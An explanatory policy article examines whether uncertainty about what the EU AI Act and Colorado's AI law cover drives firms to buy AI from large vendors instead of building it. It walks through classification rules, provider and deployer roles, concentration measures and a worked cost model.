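# Does uncertainty about what AI rules cover push deployment toward a few large providers?

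## What exactly is the claim?

Governments have begun to regulate artificial intelligence according to what a system does and who supplies it. The European Union's AI Act, published in 2024, bans a few uses and puts its heaviest duties on the "high-risk" systems it allows, which include software for hiring staff. Firms with borderline cases often cannot tell whether a rule covers them. One argument in AI policy is that this uncertainty distorts competition by leading firms to stop making their own AI and buy it from large vendors, which leaves the market in fewer hands.

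### One company's choice

A recruitment company with 60 staff might want software to help its recruiters get through incoming CVs. It could build a tool by adapting an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run) to its own files and running it on rented servers. Or it could buy one by licensing a finished tool from a large vendor. Buying here also includes paying to use a model that a vendor hosts.

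The legal answer is clear at the extremes. Under the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), a tool that scores or ranks applicants is high-risk, while a tool that only organises CVs into a searchable database is exempt. But suppose the company also wants the model to write a short summary of each candidate. The Commission counts "competence profiles" that affect shortlisting as high-risk, but allows that tools presenting plain facts may fall outside that category. A summary leaves things out, and a recruiter with four hundred applications will read the summaries and skip most of the CVs. A careful lawyer could argue either way about whether the summaries are competence profiles. McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight* (2026) adds that any system that profiles people, meaning that it processes personal data automatically to evaluate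 them, loses the exemption altogether. The law firm thinks this covers a large part of the AI that personnel departments use.

The company may also be unsure who would carry the duties. The Act's definitions, on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, distinguish two roles. A provider develops an AI system or model and places it on the market, or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system in its professional work. Putting a system into service includes using it oneself, so if the company builds the summariser for its own recruiters, it becomes the provider. If it licenses the tool, the vendor is the provider and the company is only a deployer, with fewer duties. The open-weight model underneath will often be a general-purpose model, one that can do many kinds of task and go into many products, and it has its own provider. In some cases, adapting that model makes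 the company a provider of the modified version too, as the law firm CMS explains in *General-purpose AI models*. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, argues that this scheme is already hard to apply in practice, since many firms now combine several models and services.

Scope uncertainty is doubt about whether a rule applies to a given system or firm, or about which firm in the supply chain carries the duties. Compliance cost is what a firm pays to meet a rule that it knows applies. For the recruitment company, that would be the cost of risk management, documentation, record-keeping and human oversight. Uncertainty and cost tend to occur together, and people who complain about AI rules seldom separate them, but a regulator can remove one and leave the other. If the Commission announced that CV summaries are high-risk, the company would no longer be in doubt, but it would have to pay the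 full cost of compliance.

A large vendor may also offer an indemnity, which the company cannot give itself. An indemnity is a contractual promise to pay another party's legal costs and damages for a defined kind of claim, so how much it reassures the company depends on which claims the contract names.

### The chain

Put as a chain, the claim has four links:

1. The coverage of AI rules is unclear to a good many firms.
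2. Because of that doubt, firms buy AI that they would otherwise have built.
3. The firms that buy go to large vendors.
4. The market for AI becomes more concentrated as a result.

All four steps could hold and the effect could still be tiny, because it depends on the size of each step as well as its direction. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30 percent of firms are in real doubt, that doubt leads one in ten of those to buy instead of build, and that 70 percent of the new buyers choose a large vendor. Then about 2 percent of all firms have moved from building to a large vendor.

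Lawyers' complaints that the law is vague are weak evidence of unclear coverage, because law firms sell advice on unclear law. Slaughter and May wrote in *The EU AI Act*, a September 2026 briefing, that many of the issues that matter most to providers "remain unclear", and the firm is probably right. Better evidence would be regulators or courts giving different answers about the same system after the official guidance is out. This part of the claim would fail if most firms' uses turned out to be far from any legal boundary, or if firms near a boundary had no doubts because they didn't know about it, as with an employer who has never heard of the AI Act.

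Showing that doubt itself moves firms from building to buying is much harder, because it requires comparing firms that face the same duties and differ only in how sure they are that those duties apply. The Commission's guidance offers one possible test. It was due on 2 February 2026, and a draft came out on 19 May. The draft listed some tasks as exempt, such as scheduling interviews, and left others open. If doubt had been holding firms back, in-house building should have picked up for the exempt tasks and not for the open ones. If it didn't, something else was driving the choice.

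A third response to uncertainty is to do nothing. TechRound's *Experts Comment* (2026) reports an industry survey in which 58 percent of EU and UK developers said regulation had delayed their launches. A delayed product is a loss, but it isn't a purchase from a large vendor. Buying doesn't remove the uncertainty either. If CV summaries are high-risk, a recruitment company that licenses a summariser is the deployer of a high-risk system. It has fewer duties than if it had built the tool, and it has a vendor to contact, which may or may not be enough to persuade it to buy.

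A company that does buy might well choose a mid-sized maker of recruitment software over a technology giant, and if most buyers did the same, this step of the argument would fail. Testing it requires a record of whom firms buy from, split by how exposed they feel to the law. Uncertainty could also favour large vendors by keeping small ones out of the market. Slaughter and May warn that the Act could be an open-ended risk for providers outside the EU, including small ones without the resources for compliance work. If small vendors stay out of Europe for that reason, European buyers will end up with large ones whatever they would have preferred.

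The last link in the claim is that concentration is higher than it would have been with clear rules, so a rise in concentration is neither necessary nor sufficient to establish it. Testing it requires a comparison with places or products that the rules don't touch. That is hard to do now because the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses such as hiring apply only from 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026. The EU postponed them partly because the technical standards were late, and by October only one of those standards had appeared. McCann FitzGerald add that systems already in use by the 2027 date are exempt unless their design changes significantly or a public authority uses them. Any effect these rules have on hiring software now comes from anticipation. That is why much of the measured evidence on this kind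 of effect comes from the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, enforced since May 2018.

Whether concentration would make AI easier or harder to oversee is a separate question, and it could do either even if all four links hold. A regulator might find it simpler to deal with five vendors than with five thousand companies running their own summarisers. But the five vendors might be hard to influence, and one mistake by any of them could reach thousands of customers at once. The answer depends on oversight leverage, which is how much a regulator can change behaviour across a market by acting on a given firm.

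### Which market?

"The AI market" is at least three markets, for models, cloud hosting and finished applications, and a single decision can make one more concentrated and another less. If the recruitment company adapts an open-weight model on rented servers, it pays only a cloud company. If it licenses a small software company's tool that runs on a large laboratory's model, the application market becomes slightly less concentrated and the model market slightly more. A firm that writes its own software around a hosted model can count as the provider of the resulting system in law, though in the market it is another customer of the laboratory.

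The layers also overlap in ownership, since one organisation often fills several roles, such as a cloud company that also trains models and distributes applications (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026). Their paper, *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, uses over 13,000 public documents to map relationships among about 9,700 organisations. The map is densest around the large model providers and omits private deals, so it shows who is connected to whom better than it measures shares.

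The layers below the cloud, chips and the machines that make them, are extremely concentrated. But the recruitment company's summariser runs on much the same chips whether the company builds or buys it, so legal doubt can hardly explain that concentration.

### Measuring concentration

The usual measure of market concentration is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of each firm's market share in percent. Three firms with shares of 50, 30 and 20 percent give 2,500 + 900 + 400 = 3,800. A single firm with the whole market gives 10,000, and many tiny firms give a figure near zero. The US Department of Justice considers a market moderately concentrated between 1,000 and 1,800 and highly concentrated above that (*Herfindahl-Hirschman Index*). Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same figure, which is about 2.6 for an index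 of 3,800. Some economists write shares as fractions, which turns 3,800 into 0.38 (ProMarket, *An Explainer on How Market Concentration Is Measured*, 2024).

The index doesn't show whether AI that firms build for themselves counts as part of the market, and that choice matters a good deal here. Suppose three vendors supply 80 of the 100 AI systems in use, twenty companies have each built one of the rest, and those twenty then give up building their own.

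| | Vendor A | Vendor B | Vendor C | Built in-house | Index, vendors only | Index, all systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 40 | 24 | 16 | 20 | 3,800 | 2,452 |
| The twenty buy in the same proportions as everyone else | 50 | 30 | 20 | 0 | 3,800 | 3,800 |
| All twenty buy from A | 60 | 24 | 16 | 0 | 4,432 | 4,432 |

In the middle row, the vendors' market looks the same as before, but every system in use now comes from one of three firms. A study that counts only vendors' sales would show no effect. Moving from building to buying therefore concentrates the supply of AI even if buyers don't prefer large vendors, and such a preference would concentrate it further.

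Figures for the model layer vary widely. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, puts the index for use of the most advanced models near 1,150 and the index for cloud platforms at 1,410, both below the American threshold for high concentration. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) puts the model index for early 2026 at 2,086. A survey of business users by Menlo Ventures (2025), a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic, found shares of 32 percent for Anthropic, 25 for OpenAI, 20 for Google, 9 for Meta's Llama and 1 for DeepSeek, which give an index a little over 2,100 before counting the rest. In another venture firm's survey of 100 chief information officers at very large companies, OpenAI had 56 percent of spending on models, according to eMarketer's *OpenAI leads, Anthropic surges as enterprise AI shifts to multi-model reality*. That share alone adds more than 3,100 to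 the index. These sources measure different things (usage or spending, all customers or only very large ones), so almost any view of the market's concentration could find support in one of them.

The concentration index in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* stood at 4,558 in early 2023 and has fallen in every later period listed, while the EU was finishing the Act and starting to apply it. This doesn't refute the claim, since concentration might have fallen faster under clearer rules, but it does mean there has been no consolidation in the model market over this period to cite as evidence. The market for applications is younger and harder to measure, but it doesn't look dominated by a few companies either. Menlo Ventures (2025) counted at least 50 AI products with more than $100 million in annual recurring revenue in its year-end report.

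### Other explanations

Even where large vendors are winning, scope uncertainty has three rivals to beat.

Compliance cost is the closest of them, and the one that suppliers tend to complain about. Chris Elsins of the software company Domino Data Lab told Computer Weekly that current rules "are unintentionally privileging firms that can afford regulatory overhead". If the paperwork for a hiring tool cost €200,000 (an invented figure), a company building the tool for itself would bear all of it, while a vendor with a thousand customers would bear €200 for each. The vendor would have this advantage even if the law were clear. Clear guidance removes uncertainty but not the cost of compliance, and it may leave firms that had hoped they were exempt worse off. The evidence often doesn't separate cost from uncertainty. The developers' survey that TechRound cites attributes the delays to regulation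 and the losses to legal uncertainty, and puts those losses at €94,000 to €322,000 a year for the average firm.

Economies of scale would favour large vendors even without any AI law. Training a leading model has a large one-time cost, which a provider with many users can spread across them. This is consistent with the regression in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, in which prices rise by only about 0.43 percent for every 1 percent rise in training cost. Customers who have built their work around one model also find it expensive to leave, which is a central mechanism in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026).

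Finally, businesses may choose large firms because their products are better. Menlo Ventures' *Enterprise LLM Spend Reaches $8.4B as Anthropic Overtakes OpenAI* (2025), based on a survey of 150 technical leaders, reports that performance decides which vendor businesses choose. It also reports that OpenAI's share of business use halved in under two years while Anthropic took the lead. Both are large vendors, so a preference for large vendors cannot explain that shift. It might explain the low shares of Llama and DeepSeek, whose open weights make them a natural starting point for a company that wants to build its own system. DeepSeek had 1 percent of business use in Menlo's survey, yet *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* reports that its share of the model market rose from zero to 13 percent within 18 months. Legal caution among businesses could explain that gap, but so could weaker performance on the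 work they care about or distrust of a Chinese supplier.

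## Where is the coverage of AI rules unclear today?

The AI Act creates uncertainty about scope (what it covers and who is responsible), but also about timing and compliance. A firm can be certain that its system is high-risk and still not know when its duties begin or exactly what it must do to meet them. Complaints about the Act often mix uncertainty about timing with uncertainty about scope, although the natural response to uncertain timing is to wait.

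The most complete official guidance on coverage is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which exempts a CV database but not a tool that ranks CVs. The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can authoritatively interpret the EU AI Act. They were still a first draft in September 2026, when Slaughter and May reviewed the Act's open questions. According to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded, the Commission aimed to finalise them by the end of 2026.

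### What is an AI system, and where does one end?

The Act applies to "AI systems", and the deciding test is whether the software infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. The recruitment company's CV summariser runs on a large language model, so it clearly infers. A filter that follows a manager's written rule to drop every applicant without a driving licence is ordinary software, not an AI system.

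It is unclear whether the Act covers some statistical tools. The Commission's separate 2025 guidelines on the definition of AI put "basic data processing" and "simple prediction systems" outside the Act, and name linear and logistic regression among the methods that can fall outside it. Yet banks have long used logistic regression to score loan applicants, and the Act lists the credit scoring of individuals as high-risk. A bank could cite the definition to argue that its old scoring model falls outside the Act, while a regulator could cite the high-risk list to argue that the Act was meant to cover it. Slaughter and May think the guidelines add little to the Act's own wording, and see many makers of data-analysis and decision-support tools facing the same uncertainty.

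It can also be unclear how much software makes up one system. Suppose the recruitment company uses one tool to extract facts from CVs, a second to rank candidates using those facts, and a third to book interviews once the recruiters have chosen. The extraction tool would probably be exempt on its own. But the European Commission treats several AI systems as one where their joint output materially influences a decision about a person, so that providers can't escape the rules by splitting a product into harmless-looking parts. The extraction tool and the ranker therefore count as a single high-risk system. The booking tool is not part of that system if it is "genuinely separable" and contributes nothing to the choice of candidates.

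This helps with deliberate evasion more than with ordinary software architecture. Slaughter and May point out that the Commission hasn't explained where a single system begins and ends, or whether its approach applies outside the question of exemptions. A firm that draws the boundary widely has more to document, log and supervise. The Commission applies the same principle to AI agents that work together through linked actions. The boundary will be even harder to draw there, because an agent that picks its own tools as it goes has no fixed set of parts.

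### Which uses are high-risk?

AI can be classed as high-risk in two ways. One covers AI that is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, where the product needs an outside safety assessment. In the recitals to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, legislators wrote that the old definition of "safety component" did not give providers "the necessary clarity", and they replaced it. A component now has a safety function only if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. Software that shortens the wait for a lift would not qualify, unlike software that stops the lift's doors from closing on a passenger.

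That is an improvement, but the new definition still includes components whose failure endangers people, whatever their purpose. If a fault in the waiting-time software could move the lift while its doors were open, the manufacturer would again be unsure whether the rules covered the software.

The other route is a list of uses in eight areas, among them employment, education, credit and policing. It is Annex III of the Act, and it is the part that touches most ordinary businesses. The provider classifies its own system, and the steps run roughly like this:

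1. The provider checks whether the system's intended purpose is on the list. What counts is the purpose that the provider describes in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. Adding a human reviewer does not take a system off the list.
2. If the purpose is on the list and the system profiles people, it is high-risk and no exception applies.
3. If it does not profile anyone, the provider may use the exception in Article 6(3), provided that the system meets at least one of four conditions. It performs a narrow procedural task, or improves the result of work that a person has already finished, or detects patterns in past decisions without replacing human judgement, or prepares for an assessment that comes later.
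4. A provider that relies on the exception must write down its reasoning and register the system in an EU database. Regulators can overrule the classification, and can fine a provider that misclassified its system to avoid the rules.

The European Commission wants providers to read the four conditions narrowly. The examples are the most useful part of the draft. Several compare nearly identical tools to show how a small change in the task changes whether a tool meets the conditions.

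| Task | Exempt or outside the list | High-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Job descriptions | Writes one from skills that a recruiter has listed | Works out for itself which skills the job requires |
| Past hiring decisions | Audits anonymised records for inconsistencies | Also evaluates the recruiters who made the decisions |
| Applicants' backgrounds | Confirms a professional membership against an official register | Rates each applicant as low, medium or high risk |
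| Matching people and jobs | Recommends vacancies to a candidate who asked for help | Recommends candidates to an employer |
| Creditworthiness | Scores a company from its accounts | Scores a person |

This settles a good deal for someone designing a hiring tool. The remaining uncertainty is mostly about how much a tool influences a decision. The exception depends on whether a system "materially" influences a decision, while the Commission elsewhere asks whether a tool "appreciably" influences it, and neither word has a defined threshold. The same software may also influence one recruiter more than another, depending on how much each relies on its output.

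The recruitment company's candidate summaries show how much the draft clarifies. A system that evaluates a case or makes a specific recommendation about it cannot count as preparatory. The Commission also says that profiling always involves some prediction, assessment or judgement. A summary that lists employers, dates and degrees therefore seems to avoid both evaluation and profiling, but one that calls the candidate a strong communicator does not. A language model will write both kinds unless the company restricts it, so the classification may depend on how tightly the company instructs the model and whether it records that restriction in the system's documentation. This answer is workable, but a small firm without a lawyer would struggle to find it.

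The draft is also inconsistent in two places. The Commission describes sole traders as natural persons even in their business dealings, which would put a tool that scores them in the credit category. Yet in its own example, a tool that scores the owner of an unincorporated business falls outside that category when it uses only business data. The Commission also calls the CV database a narrow procedural task but cites the provision on preparatory tasks. A final version could easily fix both problems, but until then a provider can cite the draft for either side of the sole-trader question.

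A passage in the European Commission's chapter on general principles could matter more than all the hiring examples, because it covers the general assistants many firms use, which can both draft emails and rank CVs. The Commission takes the view that if a provider presents such a system as useful for almost anything, without consistently excluding high-risk uses, its intended purpose includes those uses and the system is high-risk. An exclusion in the terms of service isn't enough if the marketing contradicts it. An assistant probably avoids the high-risk classification if its vendor rules out hiring decisions in the contract, documentation and advertising, but probably not if the contract rules them out and an advertisement shows a recruiter using it. A large share of the assistants now on sale fall between these two cases. Because the classification depends on the vendor's own description,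 a customer may find it hard to tell whether the assistant it bought is high-risk.

### When does a foreign firm fall under the Act?

The Act covers any provider that places a system on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. It also covers providers and deployers outside the EU if someone uses the system's output in the EU. This second rule was meant, at least in part, to stop firms from sending European data abroad for processing and bringing back only the result. For example, if a Dutch employer has a contractor in India rank its applicants by AI, the Act covers the contractor.

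The rule goes much further if read literally. Slaughter and May give the example of a single piece of AI-generated content made in the United States, India or China that someone shares on social media in the EU. The Commission has since written, in its guidelines on the Act's transparency duties, that "incidental, unforeseeable or unauthorised downstream use" should not by itself trigger those duties. That probably protects the maker of the content. It is less helpful to a firm that must prove a use was unauthorised, because the Commission has said elsewhere that usage terms alone may not be enough.

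Here it is unclear whether the rules cover a firm at all, and Slaughter and May expect some foreign providers to respond by delaying or withholding features in Europe.

### Who carries the duties?

A deployer can become a provider without intending to. Under Article 25 of the Act, a firm takes on the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system already on the market, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk.

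If the recruitment company licenses a CV-ranking tool and sells it to clients under its own brand, it becomes the provider, unless its contract with the vendor assigns the duties differently. The company may also become the provider if it retrains the tool on its own past hires, the vendor didn't plan for such a change, and the change affects the tool's compliance. If the company ranks applicants with an assistant sold only for drafting letters, it has arguably changed the assistant's purpose and become the provider of a high-risk system.

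The last case is difficult because it can apply without any change to the software. Slaughter and May ask whether using a system for a new high-risk task is enough to modify its purpose. A recruiter pasting CVs into a chat window might be enough, or the company might need to have set up the use deliberately. The European Commission has not yet answered the question, but it is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25 with more detail on when each trigger applies.

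This doubt is tied to the one about general assistants, because the change-of-purpose trigger applies only to systems that weren't already high-risk. If the vendor's broad marketing had already made its assistant high-risk, a customer who uses it to rank CVs hasn't changed its purpose, and the vendor is still the provider. If the vendor had properly excluded hiring, the customer's use makes the assistant high-risk, and the customer becomes the provider. The customer's legal position can therefore depend on how carefully the vendor worded its marketing. The draft guidelines don't state this, but it seems to follow from their reading of intended purpose.

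An accidental provider may also be unable to do what the law requires. A provider of a high-risk system must document how the system works and manage its risks, and Slaughter and May see "a degree of legal fiction" in expecting this of a firm with little access to the system. The original provider must help the new one, but under Article 25 it need not hand over its documentation if it had clearly ruled out turning its system into a high-risk one. The documentation is therefore hardest to get for the firms most likely to become providers by accident.

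### When does adapting a model make a firm its provider?

Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines for providers of general-purpose models, a firm that modifies an open-weight model becomes the provider of the modified version if the modification takes more than one third of the computing power used to train the original. Computing power is measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are single arithmetic steps.

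Developers don't always publish how much compute they used to train the original model. A modifier that cannot find this figure uses a third of a fixed threshold instead. The threshold is 10²³ FLOP for most models, roughly the level at which the Commission starts to regard a model as general-purpose. It is 10²⁵ FLOP for models that the Act places in its "systemic risk" class because of their exceptional capabilities.

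A rough calculation shows how far an ordinary firm is from this line. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, or word fragment, that the model reads. Say the company adapts a model with 7 billion parameters, using 100,000 CVs of about 1,000 tokens each, and runs through them three times. That takes

6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (10⁸) × 3 ≈ 1.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

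The limit is a third of 10²³, or about 3.3 × 10²², which is roughly 2,600 times what one adaptation uses. The company could adapt its model every day for seven years before the total reached that limit.

This is the Act's clearest boundary, and it favours firms that build on open models. But the amount of computing is a poor guide to what a modification does, since one that takes little computing can remove a model's safeguards. The Commission itself calls training compute "an imperfect proxy", as Slaughter and May note in their discussion of the systemic-risk class. The test also determines only who provides the model. A company that builds a hiring tool around its adapted model is still the provider of that tool, and still faces the doubts about how the tool is classified.

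### When do the rules start?

The timetable was also uncertain for a while. In May 2023 the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies to produce technical standards on high-risk AI by April 2025. They missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025, according to the European Parliament Research Service. A provider that follows a standard the EU has officially adopted is presumed to comply with the corresponding duties. The Commission's own guidelines were late too. A senior Commission official signalled the delay on 26 January 2026, a week before the guidelines were due, according to the American law firm Barnes & Thornburg.

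The EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for hiring and the other listed uses, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The European Parliament adopted its position on 16 June and the member states decided on 29 June (Council of the EU, 2026). The amending regulation is dated 8 July, appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and took effect three days later, less than a week before the old deadline.

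Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and thinks the EU mainly gave itself more time. She gives too little weight to the new definition of a safety component, but she is largely right about the listed uses. The rules on which hiring tools are covered are the same as in 2024, apart from what the draft guidelines add.

The rules will apply in December 2027 whether or not the supporting standards and guidance exist, because negotiators dropped an earlier idea of tying the start date to their availability. The one standard published by October 2026 covers only quality management in organisations that provide AI systems. A firm can therefore know that its tool is high-risk and when the rules will apply, but not what compliance will involve, and clearer rules on scope would not solve that problem.

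The exemption for systems already in use also covers later sales. According to the EU's recitals, a provider that lawfully placed even one unit on the market before the cut-off can keep selling the same type and model without new duties until the design changes significantly. A vendor whose software is on the market in 2027 can therefore keep selling it to new customers, but a company that builds its first hiring tool in 2028 gets no such relief. This advantage for existing suppliers does not come from uncertainty about the rules, and anyone who later finds that firms in Europe are buying AI systems instead of building them will have to allow for it.

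How long the advantage lasts depends on what counts as a significant change in design, which is unclear. Vendors of AI products often replace the underlying model several times a year, and a regulator could treat a new model as a significant change or as routine maintenance.

### How often is classification in doubt?

The best-known estimate comes from appliedAI, a German organisation that promotes the use of AI in business. For *AI Act: Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective* (2023), its staff tried to classify 106 AI systems used in business functions. They judged 18 percent to be high-risk and 42 percent not to be, and could not decide on the other 40 percent. The share of high-risk systems in the sample could therefore have been anywhere from 18 to 58 percent. Much of the doubt concerned employment, critical infrastructure, law enforcement and product safety.

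People still cite the 40 percent figure in arguments about the Act, but it is out of date. The study came out before the EU agreed on the final text and several years before the Commission supplied its examples. A team working through the same list today could settle many of the employment cases from the table above. The study also sampled a collection of systems rather than surveying what firms use, so a rarely used tool counted as much as a common one.

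Other early studies have similar limits. In a survey of 113 European AI start-ups in late 2022, also involving appliedAI, a third expected their systems to be high-risk, whereas the Commission had assumed 5 to 15 percent. The gap may reflect confusion among the founders, optimism at the Commission, or a sample with many health and hiring firms. Hauer, Krafft and colleagues, in *Quantitative study about the estimated impact of the AI Act* (2023), classified products and projects from a German national database against the first draft of the law. They found that the Act would regulate only about 30 percent of them, but that it was often unclear whether a provision applied.

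All of this work predates the final law, so it shows that classification was hard in 2023 but not how often it is unclear today. The share of unclear cases has probably fallen for hiring and credit tools since the Commission published its draft. It may have risen for general assistants, which businesses barely used when appliedAI chose its sample.

Even a good estimate of the share of AI systems whose coverage is unclear would not directly give the share of firms affected. If each system independently had a 40 percent chance of being unclear, about 92 percent of firms with five systems would have at least one unclear case. At 10 percent, the figure would be 41 percent. But a great many firms use AI only for tasks like drafting letters, and they may have no unclear case at all. Testing the argument about concentration requires the share of firms in real doubt, weighted towards those that might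 otherwise have built something, and none of these studies measured it.

### The United States

The rules are less settled for American firms, which often don't know whether a rule will exist at all. Colorado is the clearest example. Governor Jared Polis signed the state's Senate Bill 24-205 in May 2024, despite stating reservations. It was the first broad state law on AI in important decisions about people, and it covered any AI system that made, or was a "substantial factor" in making, a "consequential decision" about someone's education, job, loan, housing, insurance, health care, legal services or essential government services.

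Colorado's law clearly covered a system that refused loans without human involvement, and clearly did not cover a spam filter. The unclear term was "substantial factor", which the law defined to include anything generated by AI that assisted in a consequential decision and was capable of altering the outcome. Almost any information a decision-maker sees could alter the outcome. The definition also included any AI-generated content about a person that served as a basis for the decision, so the law would almost certainly have covered the CV summaries whose status is doubtful under the EU AI Act. The law excluded a list of everyday technologies such as spreadsheets and spell-checkers, except where they were a substantial factor in a consequential decision, so the exclusion depended on the same unclear term.

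Businesses in Colorado could face the accidental provider problem too. The heavier duties of a "developer" also fell on a business that "intentionally and substantially" modified someone else's system, so a firm adapting a purchased tool had to work out whether its changes met that standard.

Colorado's law was to apply from 1 February 2026, but in August 2025 the legislature postponed it to 30 June 2026. In May 2026, before it took effect, the legislature replaced it with a narrower law that starts on 1 January 2027. The new law relies more on notices, explanations and human review, and drops the general duty of care against discrimination. It applies when a technology "materially influences" a consequential decision. The EU's rules also use the word "materially", which is just as hard to measure there. An employer that bought a compliance package in 2025 would have wasted some of its money,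 while one that waited would have avoided the cost of preparing for a law that never applied.

The dispute over whether the federal government should override state AI laws adds to the uncertainty. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump used an executive order to criticise Colorado's law by name, tell the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and threaten to withhold some federal funding from states that kept them. When Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the Colorado law in April 2026, the Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side.

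An executive order cannot cancel a state law; that takes an act of Congress or a court ruling. Until then, a firm operating in several states has to plan for laws that may be invalidated, and its lawyers cannot resolve this uncertainty by studying the laws' definitions more closely.

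## How does unclear coverage change the choice to build or buy?

A firm that cannot find out whether a rule covers it still has to choose its software. Economists who study the law have worked on the general version of this problem for decades, and their main result is that doubt about where the law draws its line can make a firm either too careful or not careful enough. This complicates the argument that unclear coverage pushes deployment toward a few large providers.

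### Two opposing forces

*Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (Calfee and Craswell, 1985), a working paper from the US Federal Trade Commission, models a firm whose business puts other people at risk. One example is a railway whose sparks may set fire to the fields beside the track. The railway can reduce the risk by running fewer trains or spending more on spark arresters. A court will make it pay for the fires if it took more than a "reasonable" risk, but it has to choose before it knows where the court will set the limit.

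Suppose, with invented numbers, that the railway already takes the amount of care that is best for everyone, so that one more precaution would cost it 2 and spare the farmers 2. It has a 50 percent chance of losing in court, and if it loses it pays for the whole expected harm of 100. The precaution saves it 1 in expected damages, so if that were the only effect, the railway would take too little care. But the precaution also makes it less likely to lose. If the chance of losing falls by three percentage points, the railway saves about another 3. It then saves about 4 by spending 2, and ends up more careful than it should be. If the chance falls by only half a point, the total saving is 1.5 and the railway takes too little care.

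In Calfee and Craswell's notation, the firm goes too far when

F′(x\*) L(x\*) > [1 − F(x\*)] L′(x\*).

Here x\* is the best level of risk, L is the expected harm, F is the chance that a court finds a given level of risk unlawful, and L′ and F′ are the rates at which L and F rise with risk. The left side is what the firm gains by becoming less likely to pay at all. The right side is the part of any extra harm that it expects not to pay for.

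The design of the penalty strongly affects which side is larger. If a slight breach makes the firm pay for all the harm, the left side is large. If the firm pays only for the harm beyond the legal limit, the left side disappears and uncertainty always leads to too little care. Fear of a ruinous loss pushes firms towards too much care.

The experimental evidence is limited. In a laboratory experiment, Hoeppner and Lyhs (*Behavior Under Vague Standards*, 2016) varied how uncertain a legal threshold was and found a U-shaped response. Their subjects moved a slider that showed the payoffs for each position, a much simpler problem than the one a recruitment company faces.

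Baker and Raskolnikov's *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* considers doubt about coverage itself, using the example of a small livestock farm that needs an American water-pollution permit only if the regulator decides it is a "significant contributor" of pollutants. The farm spends money on capturing waste to stay outside the rule, without knowing how much is enough. Vaguer rules hurt such a firm if regulators pursue the worst cases first, or if sanctions rise with the size of the breach. Missing the standard by a wide margin then costs the firm more than missing it narrowly, but it gains nothing extra by clearing the standard by a wide margin. Baker and Raskolnikov think this explains why large, well-advised companies will accept less favourable rules as long as they are clear.

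The result reverses for firms that act only after a cautious regulator has approved their plans, because the regulator might read a vague rule leniently. This exception matters little for hiring tools in Europe, where providers classify their own systems.

### A worked example

The railway can take slightly more or less care, but the recruitment company has to choose among a few distinct options. Suppose it can build its CV tool for €100,000 or buy one for €130,000. (All figures in this example are invented, and the rest are in thousands of euros.) If the rule applies, full compliance costs a builder 80 and a buyer 10. The expected penalty for ignoring a rule that applies is 400, for example from a one-in-ten chance of losing 4,000.

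The difference between 80 and 10 reflects the difference between a provider's duties and a deployer's. The buyer still has some compliance costs. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) stresses that downstream firms must make their own systems comply, whatever the model's developer has done.

| Situation | Build and ignore the rule | Build and comply | Buy and comply | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
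| The rule certainly does not apply | 100 | not needed | 130 | Build |
| The rule certainly applies | 500 | 180 | 140 | Buy |
| 50% chance that it applies | 300 | 180 | 140 | Buy |
| 5% chance that it applies | 120 | 180 | 140 | Build and ignore |
| 50% chance, and the buyer's duties cost 60 | 300 | 180 | 190 | Build and comply |

Buying a tool and ignoring the rule is never the best choice, because it carries the same risk as building one and ignoring the rule but costs 30 more.

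At even odds, every firm buys. Half of them aren't covered by the rule and would have built their own tools if they had known. This is the effect that the argument about concentration predicts, but it depends on the odds. Ignoring the rule costs 100 plus 400 times the chance that it applies, which is less than 140 when that chance is below 10 percent. Firms with such low odds all build, including the few that the rule covers. Those few would have bought if the law had been clear, so in this group doubt reduces the vendors' sales.

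The effect is largest when coverage is unlikely but not negligible, as a comparison of 100 firms with the same odds shows:

| Chance that the rule applies | Firms that buy under clear law | Firms that buy in doubt | Change due to doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 | 0 | −5 |
| 15% | 15 | 100 | +85 |
| 50% | 50 | 100 | +50 |
| 90% | 90 | 100 | +10 |

A real market would contain a mixture of firms. With 80 firms at 5 percent and 20 at 50 percent, doubt raises the number of buyers from 14 to 20, a much smaller change than in either of the middle rows.

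The penalty matters just as much. Buying and complying costs an extra 40, so firms buy when they think the probability that the rule applies is at least 40 divided by the expected penalty. With an expected penalty of 100, that threshold is 40 percent. If weak enforcement brings the expected penalty below 40, even a firm that knows the rule covers it will build and take the risk. A firm that couldn't survive a loss of 4,000 will be more cautious than these averages suggest, and may buy when the probability is well below 10 percent.

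The cost of the duties left with the buyer can reverse the result. If they cost 60 instead of 10, buying and complying costs 190 and no firm buys. Firms that put the chance of coverage at 20 percent or more build and comply at a cost of 180, and the rest build and ignore the rule. Doubt still leads some uncovered firms to spend money on compliance work they don't need, but vendors gain nothing from it.

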